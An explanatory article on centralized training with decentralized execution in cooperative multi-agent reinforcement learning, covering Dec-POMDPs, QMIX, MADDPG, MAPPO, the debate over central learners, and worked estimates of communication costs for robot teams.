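# Why centralized training with decentralized execution strains at scale in multi-agent reinforcement learning

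## How agents are trained together and then act alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule for picking its next action based on what it has observed. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same idea to several agents that share an environment, such as robots on a warehouse floor.

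Most work on cooperating agents uses centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm has access to information from the whole team. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone. Critics object to the information CTDE requires, the gap between training and use, and the burden of retraining when the team or its surroundings change. Whether they are right depends largely on what the central part of the training does.

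### A team in which nobody sees everything

Take ten robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse, each with a sensor that reaches a few metres. The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by the following parts, here filled in for the warehouse:

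- A set of agents: the ten robots.
- A set of states. The state is the full true condition of the environment, with the position of every robot and shelf and every open order. No single robot normally sees it.
- A set of actions for each agent, say four directions and waiting. One action from each robot makes a joint action, and there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 of these.
- A transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
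- A reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which gives one number for the whole team, for example +1 whenever any robot delivers a shelf.
- A set of observations for each agent, with a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations.
- A horizon (the number of steps before the task ends) or a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

A robot that acts only on its current surroundings cannot account for the jam it passed a minute ago. Each agent $i$ in a Dec-POMDP therefore acts on its local history $h_i$, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history, and a solution to the Dec-POMDP is a set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the team's reward.

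Finding the best set of policies is extremely hard. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories, so it has 2^7 = 128 possible deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384. With one more step, the pair has about 1.07 billion. The general problem is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the work can grow doubly exponentially with the number of steps. Learning methods look for good policies without guaranteeing that they are optimal.

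### Why learning alone is hard

The simplest approach is independent learning: each robot runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and the shared reward, and treats the other nine as part of the environment. The trouble is that the other nine are learning too. A robot may discover that the left aisle is usually clear, and then the others discover the same thing. This is non-stationarity. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, express it as an inequality, which for one agent's action $a_i$ reads

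$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N)$$

whenever some agent's policy has changed from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The same action in the same state now has different consequences. Old experience goes stale, which is awkward for algorithms that learn by replaying stored experience. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give rock-paper-scissors as the plain case: against an opponent who always plays rock the best reply is paper, but only until the opponent learns.

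The shared reward also causes a problem called credit assignment. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources on a grid for a common reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it. In the same step, agent B picks one up and the team receives +1, so A's algorithm reinforces walking away.

Larger teams make this worse, and Lowe and colleagues put a number on it. Let $N$ agents each choose between two actions at even odds, and let the team earn a reward only when all of them choose the required one. A single trial then gives a learning signal in the right direction with probability 0.5^N. For two agents that is one trial in four; for ten it is one in 1,024, and the rest teach nothing. (Lowe and colleagues state the result for a reward that any unanimous choice earns. In that game the true gradient at even odds is zero by symmetry, so the formula really fits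 the version with one required action.)

Even perfect estimates of individual values may not be enough for agents to coordinate. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can both pass on the left or both on the right, and each side is equally good on average. Amato points out that agents with only individual values cannot break such a tie together. Still, independent learning often performs fairly well in practice and remains competitive with CTDE.

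### Who has which information

Training schemes differ in what the learning algorithm receives and in what the agents can use once they are at work.

| Scheme | Available in training | Available to each agent in use |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized execution | All histories and actions, and the reward | All histories, through one controller or full sharing |
| CTDE | All histories and actions, the reward, often the global state | Its own history |
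| Independent learning | One agent's own history and actions, and the reward | Its own history |
| Distributed training | One agent's own data, the reward, and messages from neighbours | Its own history, usually with neighbours' messages |

Centralized execution turns the team into one large agent. This removes the coordination problem, but the controller must choose among all joint actions, and N agents with ten options each have 10^N of them. It also needs fast, reliable communication while the team acts. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, worked this way, with one agent controlling every unit.

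Distributed training has no central learner. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) introduces one such method, DG-MAPPO, in which every agent trains its own networks. Agents send messages to their neighbours, who pass them on, so information travels K links in K hops. Each agent uses these messages to approximate the global state. The agents also need a common reward, which either the environment supplies or they compute by averaging their local rewards. Many papers call such methods "fully decentralized", but Amato prefers "distributed" or "networked" because agents that exchange messages have more information than agents that learn alone.

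Amato calls CTDE "quite vague" and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He had made the same point two years earlier in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024). His working definition covers any centralized information or coordination that is available during learning but not when the agents act. This includes a simulator's true state and shared network weights. Independent learners that agree beforehand on the same random seeds, so that they replay the same episodes, are a borderline case.

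The idea of planning centrally and acting separately is older than deep learning. Economists and control theorists who studied team decisions from the 1950s onward derived a plan for the whole team and then gave each member a part. Bernstein and colleagues took the same approach in 2002 when they introduced the Dec-POMDP, in which a planner with the full model computes the policies centrally and the agents execute them separately. Accounts of the step from planning to learning differ slightly. Maisonhaute and colleagues credit Kraemer and Banerjee (2016) with the first CTDE method, while *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) also cites 2008 work by Oliehoek and colleagues. Deep versions followed within about two years of Kraemer and Banerjee's method, and most either factorize a team value or train a centralized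 critic.

### Value factorization

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn an action value $Q(h, a)$, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and acts well from then on. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. A team could learn a joint value $Q_{tot}$ for every joint action, but choosing the best one would require searching nearly ten million joint actions at each step, with access to every agent's history. Value factorization avoids this search by building $Q_{tot}$ from one value function per agent.

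Value decomposition networks, or VDN, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, simply add the individual values up. QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, allows any combination that satisfies one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

In words, the team value never falls when one agent's value rises. If so, the team value is highest when every agent picks its own highest-valued action. Each robot can therefore choose alone, and the robots' combined choices will still match the joint action that the central estimate ranks highest. This also saves computation in training, because finding the best joint action for the ten robots takes 50 individual values instead of 9,765,625 joint ones.

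Training proceeds as follows.

1. Each agent's network takes in that agent's current observation and last action, keeps a running memory of its history, and outputs one value per action.
2. Each agent takes its highest-valued action, or now and then a random one, so as to explore. The algorithm stores the observations, actions and reward together with the global state.
3. A mixing network receives the values of the actions that the agents took, one number per agent, and combines them into $Q_{tot}$. Its weights can never be negative, which enforces the condition above. Separate small networks, the hypernetworks, compute those weights from the global state.
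4. The algorithm compares $Q_{tot}$ with the team reward plus the discounted $Q_{tot}$ of the next step, and adjusts all the networks to shrink the difference. The correction passes back through the mixing network, so the state influences how much of it reaches each agent.
5. After training, the developer discards the mixing network and the hypernetworks. Each agent keeps only its own network.

The central part of QMIX receives the agents' individual values and the global state. The state enters through the hypernetworks because the team value must be monotonic in the agents' values but can depend on the state in any way.

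The condition limits what QMIX can represent. Rashid and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which two agents each choose A or B once and receive a common reward. The table adds the closest least-squares approximation that each method can reach when all four outcomes are weighted equally.

| Choices | Game 1 reward | Closest sum (VDN) | Game 2 reward | Closest monotonic fit (QMIX) |
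|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |

In game 1, B is the better choice whatever the partner does. QMIX can represent the rewards exactly, but a sum cannot, since it would need 0 + 8 to equal 1 + 1. In game 2, each agent does better by matching its partner, so no single ranking of A and B is always right. QMIX is restricted to one ranking, so it learns about the same value for three of the four outcomes. This is harmless here because (B, B) still has the highest value. But Rashid and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Mahajan and colleagues that the restriction can keep QMIX from learning the best policy, and that more random exploration makes this worse. Partial observation is another limit, because an agent that cannot tell two states apart may rank its actions wrongly in one of them, and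 no mixing network can correct the ranking.

### Centralized critics

An actor-critic method uses two networks. The actor is the policy and chooses actions. The critic estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses that estimate to tell whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Since the critic never chooses actions, it can take inputs during training that the agent won't have in use. Lowe and colleagues observe that an action-value function the agent uses to choose actions must have the same inputs in training and in use.

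Their method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), gives every agent its own actor and critic. The actor receives only that agent's observation $o_i$. The critic computes $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ holds at least the observations of all agents and, if available, further state information. If each of ten warehouse robots had an observation of 50 numbers and an action of two, its actor would take 50 numbers as input and its critic 520. Having one critic per agent lets agents have different rewards, so MADDPG works for competitors as well as for teams.

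During training, the algorithm stores every agent's observations, actions and rewards. It fits each critic to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next step, using slowly updated copies of all the actors to choose the next actions. Then it adjusts each actor's output in the direction that raises its critic's estimate. After training, the agents use only their actors.

The argument for the large critic goes back to non-stationarity. Once the actions of all agents are among the inputs, the policies behind them no longer matter for what happens next:

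$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

This makes the outcome of a single step more predictable, but the value the critic is trying to learn still shifts as the teammates' policies change, because later rewards depend on how they behave. Amato adds that a centralized critic estimates how well the current team of separately acting agents will do, not what a controller that sees everything could achieve.

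A centralized critic can help with credit assignment too. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), by Foerster and colleagues, holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the average value over the actions that this agent might have taken:

$$A_i = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

In the earlier example, agent A walked away from a resource while B collected one. Suppose the critic estimates the team's return as 1 if A walks away and 2 if A collects, and A's policy chooses each action with probability one half. The average is 1.5, so walking away scores −0.5. The algorithm now discourages walking away, even though the team's reward was positive.

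The centralized-critic method in widest use today is MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimization, from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021). Its critic estimates the value $V$ of the team's situation and does not need the agents' actions as input. After each step the algorithm computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

which is positive if things went better than the critic had predicted. With no discounting, a prediction of 10 deliveries followed by one delivery and a new prediction of 9.5 gives δ = +0.5, and the algorithm makes the actions just taken more likely. It also caps each adjustment. With a cap of 20 per cent, an action that had a probability of 0.30 gains nothing from rising above 0.36 in one round of updates. In the basic version that Amato sets out, every agent learns from the same δ, so unlike COMA it does nothing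 to separate one agent's contribution from another's. The variant in which the critic receives only local inputs goes by the name of IPPO, independent PPO.

Centralized critics receive different information in different applications, and some do not receive the full state. *GARDEN* (2026), a study of automated reward design, trains its agents with MAPPO in two games. In the cooking game Overcooked, the critic receives both agents' observations. In the combat game SMAX, it receives the global state and the remaining time, while each actor receives its local observation, its identity and the remaining time. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) applies MAPPO to a network of centres that redistribute supplies. Its critic receives the observations of all centres, the previous transfers and the quantities in transit between each pair, but not the simulator's hidden variables, such as the severity of the episode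 or the day on which a shipment will arrive.

### One network for the whole team

Often all the agents run copies of a single network, a practice called parameter sharing. If ten robots each act for 1,000 steps, the shared network trains on 10,000 steps of experience, whereas separate networks would get 1,000 each. The copies can still behave differently because each takes its own robot's history as input. Developers commonly add the agent's identity to the input too, as Rashid and colleagues do in QMIX, so that agents can take on different roles. Sharing is most natural when all agents have the same sensors and actions, but researchers have extended it to teams whose agents differ.

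Parameter sharing also blurs the line between the training schemes. Warehouse robots that each learn from their own data cannot all update one network without transmitting that data or their updates. Amato therefore counts parameter sharing as a form of CTDE, even when no critic ever receives more than one agent's observations. IPPO's standard implementations and best-known results use parameter sharing, so an "independent" learner in a published comparison may well have been trained centrally.

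## Three views on whether to keep central training

QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO all discard their central component once training ends. Researchers disagree about whether to build one at all. Some want agents to learn only from their own data and their neighbours' messages. Many others keep the central learner because a simulator already provides the information it needs. A third group thinks CTDE makes too little use of the central learner. The three groups sometimes mean different things by "central", so they are not always arguing against the same thing.

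### The case for dropping the central learner

Shahil Shaik, Yue Wang and Jonathon Smereka make the fullest recent case in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, the paper that introduced DG-MAPPO. Smereka works at the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, and the paper's examples include off-road robots, distributed sensors, and search and rescue. The argument has three premises:

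1. A central learner needs global information during training, and a large system may be unable to supply it because of bandwidth, latency or privacy. Wireless networks trade range against throughput and delay. In cluttered terrain a robot may reach only its nearest teammates.
2. CTDE optimizes policies with privileged information that the agents lose in use. This train-test mismatch can make the policies generalize poorly.
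3. Teams and surroundings change. Robots join or drop out, and the environment differs from the one in training. CTDE methods can then be brittle, and retraining them is costly.

Shaik and colleagues conclude that agents should train under the same conditions they will be deployed in. Their definition of distributed learning rules out both central training and access to the global state. The agents still exchange messages after training, so they have the same kind of information in deployment as they had in training. Few earlier methods meet this standard. Many let agents communicate but still train them with a central critic, a central mixing network or weights shared by the whole team.

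The paper's experiments test only part of this argument. They use simulated StarCraft battles, football matches and robot bodies, and the competing CTDE methods have global observations to train on in all of them. The results can show how well agents learn without that information, but not that it is ever unavailable. The experiments in the main text also train and test each team on the same task, so the premise about changing teams is supported only by reasoning.

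Shaik and colleagues assume a connected network, in which a chain of links joins any two agents. A robot that drives behind a hill and loses contact with all the others breaks that assumption, whereas an agent trained with CTDE needs no link once deployed. Dropping the central learner this way removes the need for global information in training but makes the agents depend on communication during the mission.

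Objections to a single central point are older. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, studied agents on a communication network whose links may change over time. They point out that in sensor networks and traffic systems, a central controller may not exist or may cost too much to install. It also has to communicate with every agent, which limits the size of the team and makes the system more vulnerable to attack. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, added that the whole system fails if the controller breaks down.

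Most of this is an argument against centralized execution. Under CTDE no controller remains after training, so none can fail in use. The burden of gathering data during training still applies, as does a concern about privacy. In the 2018 model each agent observes only its own reward, and agents may have different tasks, although the team's goal is the highest average reward. For example, power companies on a shared grid might be willing to cooperate but not to disclose their costs. The agents send their neighbours estimates of future reward, but never the rewards themselves, and these estimates gradually come to agree. Zhang and colleagues proved that this learning converges when the estimates are linear functions.

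However, their agents all observe the global state and everyone's actions, so the method removes the central computer but keeps the global information. Shaik and colleagues make this criticism too, and add that simple averaging of value estimates may work badly in a team whose members differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), a separate group, object in *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* that CTDE presupposes an "oracle agent" for which centralization is safe and tractable, an assumption that may not hold when the agents are far apart. But the agents in their own model also have the full state and all actions, and keep only their rewards and policies private.

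Gu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further towards learning without global information. They consider problems such as ride-sharing and traffic routing, in which many interchangeable agents move between linked places. An agent's reward and next move depend only on its own action and on how many agents are at its own place and the places next to it, so distant events take time to affect it. If a change on the far side of the network takes 20 steps to reach an agent and the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards it can still affect carry 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, of the total weight. Ignoring distant places therefore causes a limited error, which shrinks exponentially as the agent takes in a wider neighbourhood. Gu and colleagues call their scheme localized training with decentralized execution. Its guarantee depends on this local structure,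 which not every team has.

Gu and colleagues argue against central training because its computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, communication with the centre is burdensome, and the policies may not be robust in use. The first reason depends on their description of CTDE as training a central controller that dictates every agent's actions. QMIX and MADDPG train no such controller, and neither has to compare all joint actions. Gu and colleagues also accept that central training is possible in a simulator or a laboratory, which is the starting point for the defence of CTDE.

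### The case for keeping it

In defence of central training, Rashid and colleagues argue that robots and vehicles often have to act on partial observations with limited communication, but their developers can often train them in a simulator or laboratory, where the learner can read the global state and agents can exchange information freely. According to *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), a review, CTDE is particularly desirable where a simulator is available, as is often the case for robotic tasks.

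Experiments by CTDE's critics support this premise. When Shaik and colleagues tested DG-MAPPO with a shortened communication range, they trained it for 40 million steps, which would take a team of real robots about 463 days at one step per second. A developer using such a method would probably train in a simulator too, where bandwidth and latency are not obstacles. Privacy is mostly not one either, unless the simulator depends on private data.

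Agents trained with CTDE don't need to communicate when they act, so they can work where links are slow or broken. Amato adds that CTDE can scale better than centralized execution.

Defenders also hold that a shared view makes learning easier. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that the additional information helps agents assess the consequences of their actions. Rashid and colleagues add that independent learners cannot explicitly represent how the agents' actions interact, and may never converge because of non-stationarity. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport applications, lists better coordination, faster convergence and more learning from each sample among the advantages of central learning.

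If this is right, a developer should train centrally wherever possible and then give each agent a policy that uses only that agent's own history.

Defenders of central training accept that it is not always possible. Amato notes that CTDE is the only scheme that requires a separate training phase. If no such phase exists, for example because there is no central simulator, the agents must learn online without prior coordination, and decentralized training is the only option. For the same reason, CTDE does not suit a team that has to learn while it works. Maisonhaute and colleagues add that central training requires more resources and becomes more complex with each additional agent.

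Rashid and colleagues consider one version of central training, the fully centralized critic, impractical for more than a handful of agents. They developed QMIX in response, which lets a developer keep central training without feeding every observation to one large critic. Amato considers it an open question which central information to use and how.

Amato agrees with Shaik and colleagues about teams that have no training phase, but they differ on how often teams lack one. A simulator reproduces the conditions its developers thought of, and the argument for dropping the central learner is strongest when a team meets conditions they did not anticipate.

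*Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes an approach between these two positions, which it calls "decentralized training with communication". Agents share selected experiences with one another while they learn, and the benefit persists even at very low bandwidth. The paper also suggests that agents could keep learning after deployment, which might help them adjust to differences between the simulator and the real world, but it leaves testing this to future work.

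Amato's working definition would make this method a form of CTDE, because the agents share information in training that they do not need when they act. He also classes some other supposedly decentralized methods as CTDE, such as those in which agents take turns learning while the rest keep their policies fixed. So a researcher can reject a central learner, meaning one computer that receives everyone's data, and still practise CTDE in Amato's sense. Some of the disagreement between the first two groups is about what counts as CTDE, but whether real teams can gather the data, and whether the data are worth gathering, are questions of fact.

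### The case for using it more fully

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?*, answer their own question with a no. Their target is an assumption about the agents' policies. Under ordinary CTDE the probability of a joint action is a product of separate probabilities:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

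Once deployed, each agent has to choose its actions from its own history alone. Ordinary CTDE imposes the same restriction during training, and *ACPO* (2026) makes this part of the definition by requiring fully factorized policies in both phases. The global state enters a critic or a mixing network, which corrects the agents after they have acted. A robot choosing an action in the simulator therefore has no more information about its teammates than it will have in the warehouse, even though the simulator holds all of that information.

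Zhou and colleagues conclude that CTDE leaves some of the information available in central training unused. The agents explore combinations of actions inefficiently and may settle on a suboptimal joint policy. Li, Xie and Lu (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, where they call methods that use global information only through the value function "vanilla CTDE".

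Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Three agents each pick a whole number once, and they succeed only if the numbers add up to 10. If all three currently pick 3, the total is 9. Each agent's learning algorithm finds that a slightly higher number would help, so all three move to 4, and the total becomes 12. The agents have no signal about which of them should change, so they must find a working combination by trial and error.

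Now let the agents choose in turn, each with knowledge of the earlier choices. If the first picks 4 and the second 3, the third can pick 3 and complete the sum. The joint policy has become

$$\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \mu_1(a_1 \mid s)\,\mu_2(a_2 \mid s, a_1)\,\mu_3(a_3 \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

Suppose the three agents run identical policies, with nothing to tell them apart, and each independently picks 4 with probability $p$ and 3 otherwise. They succeed when exactly one of them picks 4, which happens with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. This probability is highest at $p = 1/3$, where they succeed only 4 times in 9. They could succeed every time without communicating if training had given them roles, with one agent always picking 4 and the others always picking 3. Li and colleagues want central training to find this kind of solution.

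The idea has a precedent in training single robots. A developer can give the critic the simulator's true state while the robot's policy receives only sensor readings, which is the single-agent version of a centralized critic. Or the developer can train a teacher policy on the true state and have it show a student policy which actions to take. Li and colleagues argue that a teacher can give stronger guidance because it provides actions, whereas a critic provides only values. Their method, MAGPO, adapts the teacher approach to teams by using a central guide that chooses the agents' actions in sequence. Zhou and colleagues' method, CADP, lets agents exchange advice during training and then gradually removes their dependence on it.

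The number game has simpler fixes. One is to give the shared network each agent's identity, as QMIX does. Another, used in HAPPO, is to update one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, so that three agents never all move from 3 to 4 together. Amato counts HAPPO as CTDE and notes a proof that its updates steadily improve the team when agents have full observations. Li and colleagues reply that updating agents one at a time gives up parallel training, which matters for large teams, and that HAPPO cannot use parameter sharing.

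A more serious objection is that a central policy may depend on information that no single agent will have. In the earlier example, two agents have 16,384 pairs of policies over three steps. A controller that receives both agents' observations faces 21 possible joint histories and four joint actions, so it has 4^21 policies, or about 4.4 trillion. Most of these have no equivalent among the separate policies. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues raised this objection to copying a central policy. Li and colleagues accept it as a criticism of earlier teacher methods, so they keep their guide close to policies that separate agents can carry out.

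Making fuller use of central training also requires collecting more data. Agents that exchange advice during training need each other's data when they act, not only later when a critic learns. Wherever Shaik and colleagues are right that global information is unavailable, these methods cannot be used either.

### The questions in dispute

Zhou and colleagues and Shaik and colleagues both object that CTDE leaves agents with only their own observations, but they would change it in opposite directions. Shaik and colleagues want agents to have the same kind of information in training as in execution. Zhou and colleagues want agents to have more information in training and then learn to act without it. If this privileged information does lasting harm to a policy, their approach should make things worse.

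Brittleness is harder to attribute to central training. A robot that learns independently, without a central critic, but beside the same nine partners in the same simulator, also has no experience of a tenth partner or a wet floor. To show that central training causes the brittleness, an experimenter would have to compare training schemes while holding the variety of teammates and surroundings constant. The agents would also need the same opportunities to communicate during execution, since messages from neighbours may help a team adapt however it was trained.

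| Question | Drop the central learner | Keep it | Use it more fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a learner collect the whole team's data? | Often not, because of bandwidth, latency or privacy | Yes, in a simulator or laboratory | Yes; the methods depend on it |
| Does a central critic help large teams? | It becomes a bottleneck | Central information helps, but a critic that takes in everything may not scale | It helps, but leaves much of the information unused |
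| Does privileged information harm the policies? | Yes, because agents lose it in use | Not necessarily; it depends on which information and how the learner uses it | Not if training ends with policies that agents can carry out alone |
| Does brittleness come from central training? | Yes, and retraining is costly | Not central to the case | Not central to the case |
| Do the alternatives work? | Yes, neighbours' messages can replace the centre | They are necessary without a training phase, but learning alone may be unstable | Central guidance should do better than a critic alone |

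## Sending every agent's data to one learner

Whether a central learner can collect the whole team's data depends mostly on where the team trains. In a simulator, the data are already in one place. Robots that record their work can send the recordings later. A team that learns while it works has to send its data over the same radio links it needs for the job, so bandwidth and delay are mainly a problem in this case.

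### Simulator, recordings or field

Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, trained drones in a simulator to act as radio relays for users moving on the ground. The critic received every drone's position and velocity and every user's position. In the strictest setting, each drone's policy received only what the drone could sense and what nearby drones sent it. Training took two million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 2.3 days of simulated flight, and no drone had to transmit anything to the learner.

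A simulator can be preferable even when the real network is available. In *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*, Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025) studied agents that each track a moving vehicle by asking a server for its latest position. Ten times a second, each agent decides whether to ask again, and every request adds to the congestion. The researchers considered training on real networks impractical because there are too many kinds of network and too many possible loads. The reward also depends on the vehicle's true position, which a real deployment may not reveal. They replaced the network with a single simulated queue and varied only the chance that the packet at the front gets through in a given time slot.

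The trained agents then ran on a real WiFi network with no further training. When their information was 0.2 to 0.25 seconds old on average, the tracking error was 1.20, compared with 1.12 in simulation. When it was 0.45 to 0.5 seconds old, the error was 1.80, compared with 1.53. The simulated results were close to the real ones, but less so as the network got slower. As in CTDE, training relied on information that the agents would not have in use, which the simulator supplied. The method was not CTDE, however, because each agent learned without regard to the others.

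Recorded data are an intermediate case. Suppose 50 warehouse robots work under an existing policy and each stores 100 numbers ten times a second, at four bytes per number. An eight-hour shift produces about 115 megabytes per robot and 5.8 gigabytes for the team. A shared link of 6 megabits per second could carry that in a little over two hours while the robots charge. Delay hardly matters because the robots don't need the uploaded data to act.

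Recordings contain what the robots' sensors picked up, not the true state, so a critic trained on them has to use the robots' combined observations. The robots' clocks must agree, or the learner will combine observations from different moments. The recordings also provide little information about actions that no robot tried. Methods that replay old experience, such as QMIX and MADDPG, suit training on recordings better than MAPPO, which learns from the current policy's experience and would need new recordings after each round of updates.

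The remaining case is a team that has to learn in the field, such as off-road vehicles in terrain that no simulator covered. Its training data compete with mission traffic for bandwidth, and each new policy has to be sent back to the robots. But the central learner only needs the data before its next update, so a robot can act first and transmit when the link allows. Agents that train and act on their neighbours' messages need each message before the action it is meant to inform.

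### How much each scheme transmits

The appendix to *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, the paper in which Shaik and colleagues introduced DG-MAPPO, contains formulas for the traffic. Let $|O_i|$ and $|A_i|$ be the number of values in agent $i$'s observation and action. If every agent can reach the central learner directly, the team sends

$$C_{\text{direct}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (|O_i| + |A_i|).$$

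The appendix calls this the cost per update, but the sum covers the data from one time step, so that is how the figures below use it. If agents have to pass data along from one to the next, each agent's data count once for every link they cross. With $K_i$ as the number of links between agent $i$ and the learner,

$$C_{\text{relayed}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} K_i\,(|O_i| + |A_i|).$$

In distributed training, each agent sends a message of $d$ numbers to each of its $n_i$ neighbours, and the team repeats this for $K$ hops:

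$$C_{\text{messages}} = K \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\, d.$$

Shaik and colleagues accept that central training is cheaper when every agent has a direct link to the learner. Their case rests on relaying.

Suppose 50 robots are in a line, as in a tunnel, and each can communicate only with the robots directly in front of and behind it. Each robot produces 100 numbers per step, and messages between neighbours contain 128 numbers, the width of the networks in DG-MAPPO. The central learner is just beyond one end of the line.

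- With direct links, central training costs 50 × 100 = 5,000 numbers per step.
- With relaying, the nearest robot's data cross one link and the farthest robot's cross 50. The hop counts add up to 1,275, so the cost is 127,500 numbers.
- In distributed training, the 48 inner robots have two neighbours each and the two end robots have one, which makes 98 messages per hop. One hop costs 98 × 128 = 12,544 numbers.
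- With 25 hops, distributed training costs 313,600 numbers.

Distributed training with one hop therefore sends about a tenth as much data as relayed central training. At ten hops the two send almost the same amount, and at 25 hops distributed training sends about two and a half times as much. Even with one hop, distributed training sends no less than central training over direct links.

One hop requires little communication partly because it delivers less data than central training, where the learner receives every robot's data in full. After one hop, a robot in the middle of the line has heard from two of its 49 teammates. After 25 hops, it has heard from all of them, while a robot at the end has heard from 25.

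Shaik and colleagues say their method scales linearly with team size. That holds if the number of hops stays fixed as the team grows and each robot keeps about the same number of neighbours. In its basic form, though, the method uses as many hops as there are agents, which in this example would mean sending 627,200 numbers per step. With half as many hops as agents, traffic grows with the square of the team size, as it does with relaying. If messages and observations were the same size, a line of 50 robots would then send almost twice as much as under relayed central training. The case for distributed training depends on one or a few hops being enough, which their experiments suggest is often true in teams of six to ten.

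The amount of relaying also depends on the team's shape. A line is the worst case because it puts the farthest robots as far away as possible. In a seven-by-seven grid of 49 robots, where each communicates with the robots directly beside, in front of and behind it and the learner is with the middle robot, the data cross 168 links in total. Relayed central training then sends 16,800 numbers per step, compared with 21,504 for one hop of distributed messages. Central training can therefore require less communication in a compact team, even without direct links.

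Both schemes have costs that these figures leave out. In DG-MAPPO, neighbours also average the weights of the networks that process their messages, at a cost of

$$C_{\text{averaging}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\, p,$$

where $p$ is the number of weights. This happens once per update and not at every step, but it is not small. A single message-processing layer of width 128 has 32,896 weights, so one round of averaging in the 50-robot line moves about 3.2 million numbers. With one update every 300 steps, that comes to about 10,700 numbers per step, nearly as much as a hop of messages. The formula for central training, for its part, counts only the data going to the learner and omits the new policies coming back.

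Direct links send the fewest numbers but use the most energy, because transmission energy rises faster than distance. Shaik and colleagues model it as proportional to distance raised to a power between 2 and 4, depending on the surroundings. If the robots in the line are evenly spaced and the power is 2, sending a number directly from the farthest robot takes 2,500 times as much energy as sending it to a neighbour.

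| Scheme (50 robots in a line) | Numbers sent per training step | Transmission energy, with one hop as 1 | Numbers sent per step after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, direct links | 5,000 | 342 | 0 |
| Central, relayed to one end | 127,500 | 10 | 0 |
| Distributed, 1 hop | 12,544 | 1 | 12,544 |
| Distributed, 25 hops | 313,600 | 25 | 313,600 |

The last column matters most for a team that will work for a long time after training. In the example, relayed central training sends far more during training, but one-hop distributed training sends more in total once the team has worked for about nine times as long as it trained, because its agents keep exchanging messages. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge this continuing communication load but consider it worthwhile to avoid the train-test mismatch.

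### Slow links and lost messages

Even a direct link can be slow and lose packets. Agarwal and colleagues ran their tracking agents on a grid of real WiFi radios, where between 5 and 50 agents shared one access point. Every agent sent a 1,024-byte message ten times a second. With 50 agents, this came to about 4.1 megabits per second, not counting replies, on a channel with a nominal rate of 6. Across the experiments, one-way delays ranged from 10 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and up to 60 per cent of packets failed.

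At ten steps a second, the 50 robots above would each send 400 bytes per step, which is about 1.6 megabits per second for the whole team. That is 40 per cent of the load in the WiFi experiment, so a warehouse with one access point could probably carry it, although mission traffic would have to share the channel.

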